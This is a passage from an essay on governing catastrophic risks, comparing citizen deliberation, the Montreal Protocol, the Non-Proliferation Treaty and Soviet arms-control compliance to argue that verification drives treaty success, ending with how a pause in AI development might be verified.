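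Cremer and Kemp want citizens to decide which risks to take, helped by assemblies in which ordinary people hear evidence and deliberate. They argue that people who will bear a risk have a right to a say in it, and that groups with varied experience can solve hard problems better than groups of similar experts. Voters can also stop leaders from doing something terrible. Democracies rarely let famines happen, and Cremer and Kemp cite research indicating that democracies make war less likely.

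The last argument is weaker when the victims would be foreigners rather than voters. Cremer and Kemp report that the public has little support for using nuclear weapons, but Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino found in 2017 that about 60 per cent of Americans they surveyed would approve of a nuclear strike that killed two million Iranian civilians if it saved 20,000 American soldiers. Democratic control within one country therefore leaves much of the original problem unsolved, because a national electorate can impose risks on people who have no vote.

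Cremer and Kemp also think researchers give up too easily on banning dangerous technologies. The United States tried to prolong the monsoon during the Vietnam War, and a 1976 treaty banned hostile uses of weather modification. Research into weather weapons seems to have declined afterwards. But the techniques had never worked very well, so countries gave up little by agreeing.

### Why some treaties have worked

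Countries that joined the Montreal Protocol of 1987 agreed to give up useful chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Nearly all of these countries have kept to the agreement, and they have since phased out about 99 per cent of the chemicals.

The incentives to phase out the chemicals were unusually strong. The economist Scott Barrett cites an American government estimate from 1988 that doing so would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it more than $1.3 trillion in benefits, even if no other country did the same. A country in that position can act without trusting others to follow. For countries with less to gain, the treaty restricted trade in the chemicals with non-members, and rich countries later paid much of the cost of the phase-out in poor ones. Only a few companies made most of the chemicals, and they could sell substitutes.

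Countries could also detect cheating without needing anyone's permission. In 2018 scientists noticed that the amount of one banned chemical in the air was falling more slowly than it should have. They traced much of the extra pollution to eastern China, where the authorities took action, and emissions soon fell.

Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons have had more mixed results. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections. In return, the nuclear powers promised to share civilian technology and work towards disarmament. South Africa dismantled six bombs before joining. But inspectors missed a secret programme in Iraq in the 1980s, and North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

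Scarce bomb material made inspections worthwhile, but many countries also had less need for a bomb because the United States had promised to defend them. That reason is weakening. SIPRI reports that several European countries, including Germany, want closer nuclear cooperation with France and Britain as they lose confidence in American protection. In May 2026, a conference to review the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without agreement for the third time in a row.

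The Soviet Union's arms control record shows how much checking matters. In 1972 it signed the germ weapons ban and agreements with the United States that limited missiles and missile defences. American satellites could count missile silos, and the Soviets largely respected those limits. In 1983 satellites found a radar at Krasnoyarsk that broke the missile defence agreement, and the Soviets eventually admitted the violation and took the radar down. The germ weapons ban had no inspections, and the Soviets broke it on an enormous scale. The same leaders were responsible in both cases, so their character can't explain the difference. Missiles and germs differ in military value too, but the chance of getting caught is probably a large part of the explanation.

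As Gan observes, a pause in AI development would need the agreement of only two leading powers, and both would have a great deal to lose from a catastrophe. Verifying the pause would be harder than verifying limits on missile silos but easier than verifying limits on germs. Inspectors could find large data centres and count the chips, but they would have much more trouble finding a more efficient training method, which a researcher could write down in a few pages.
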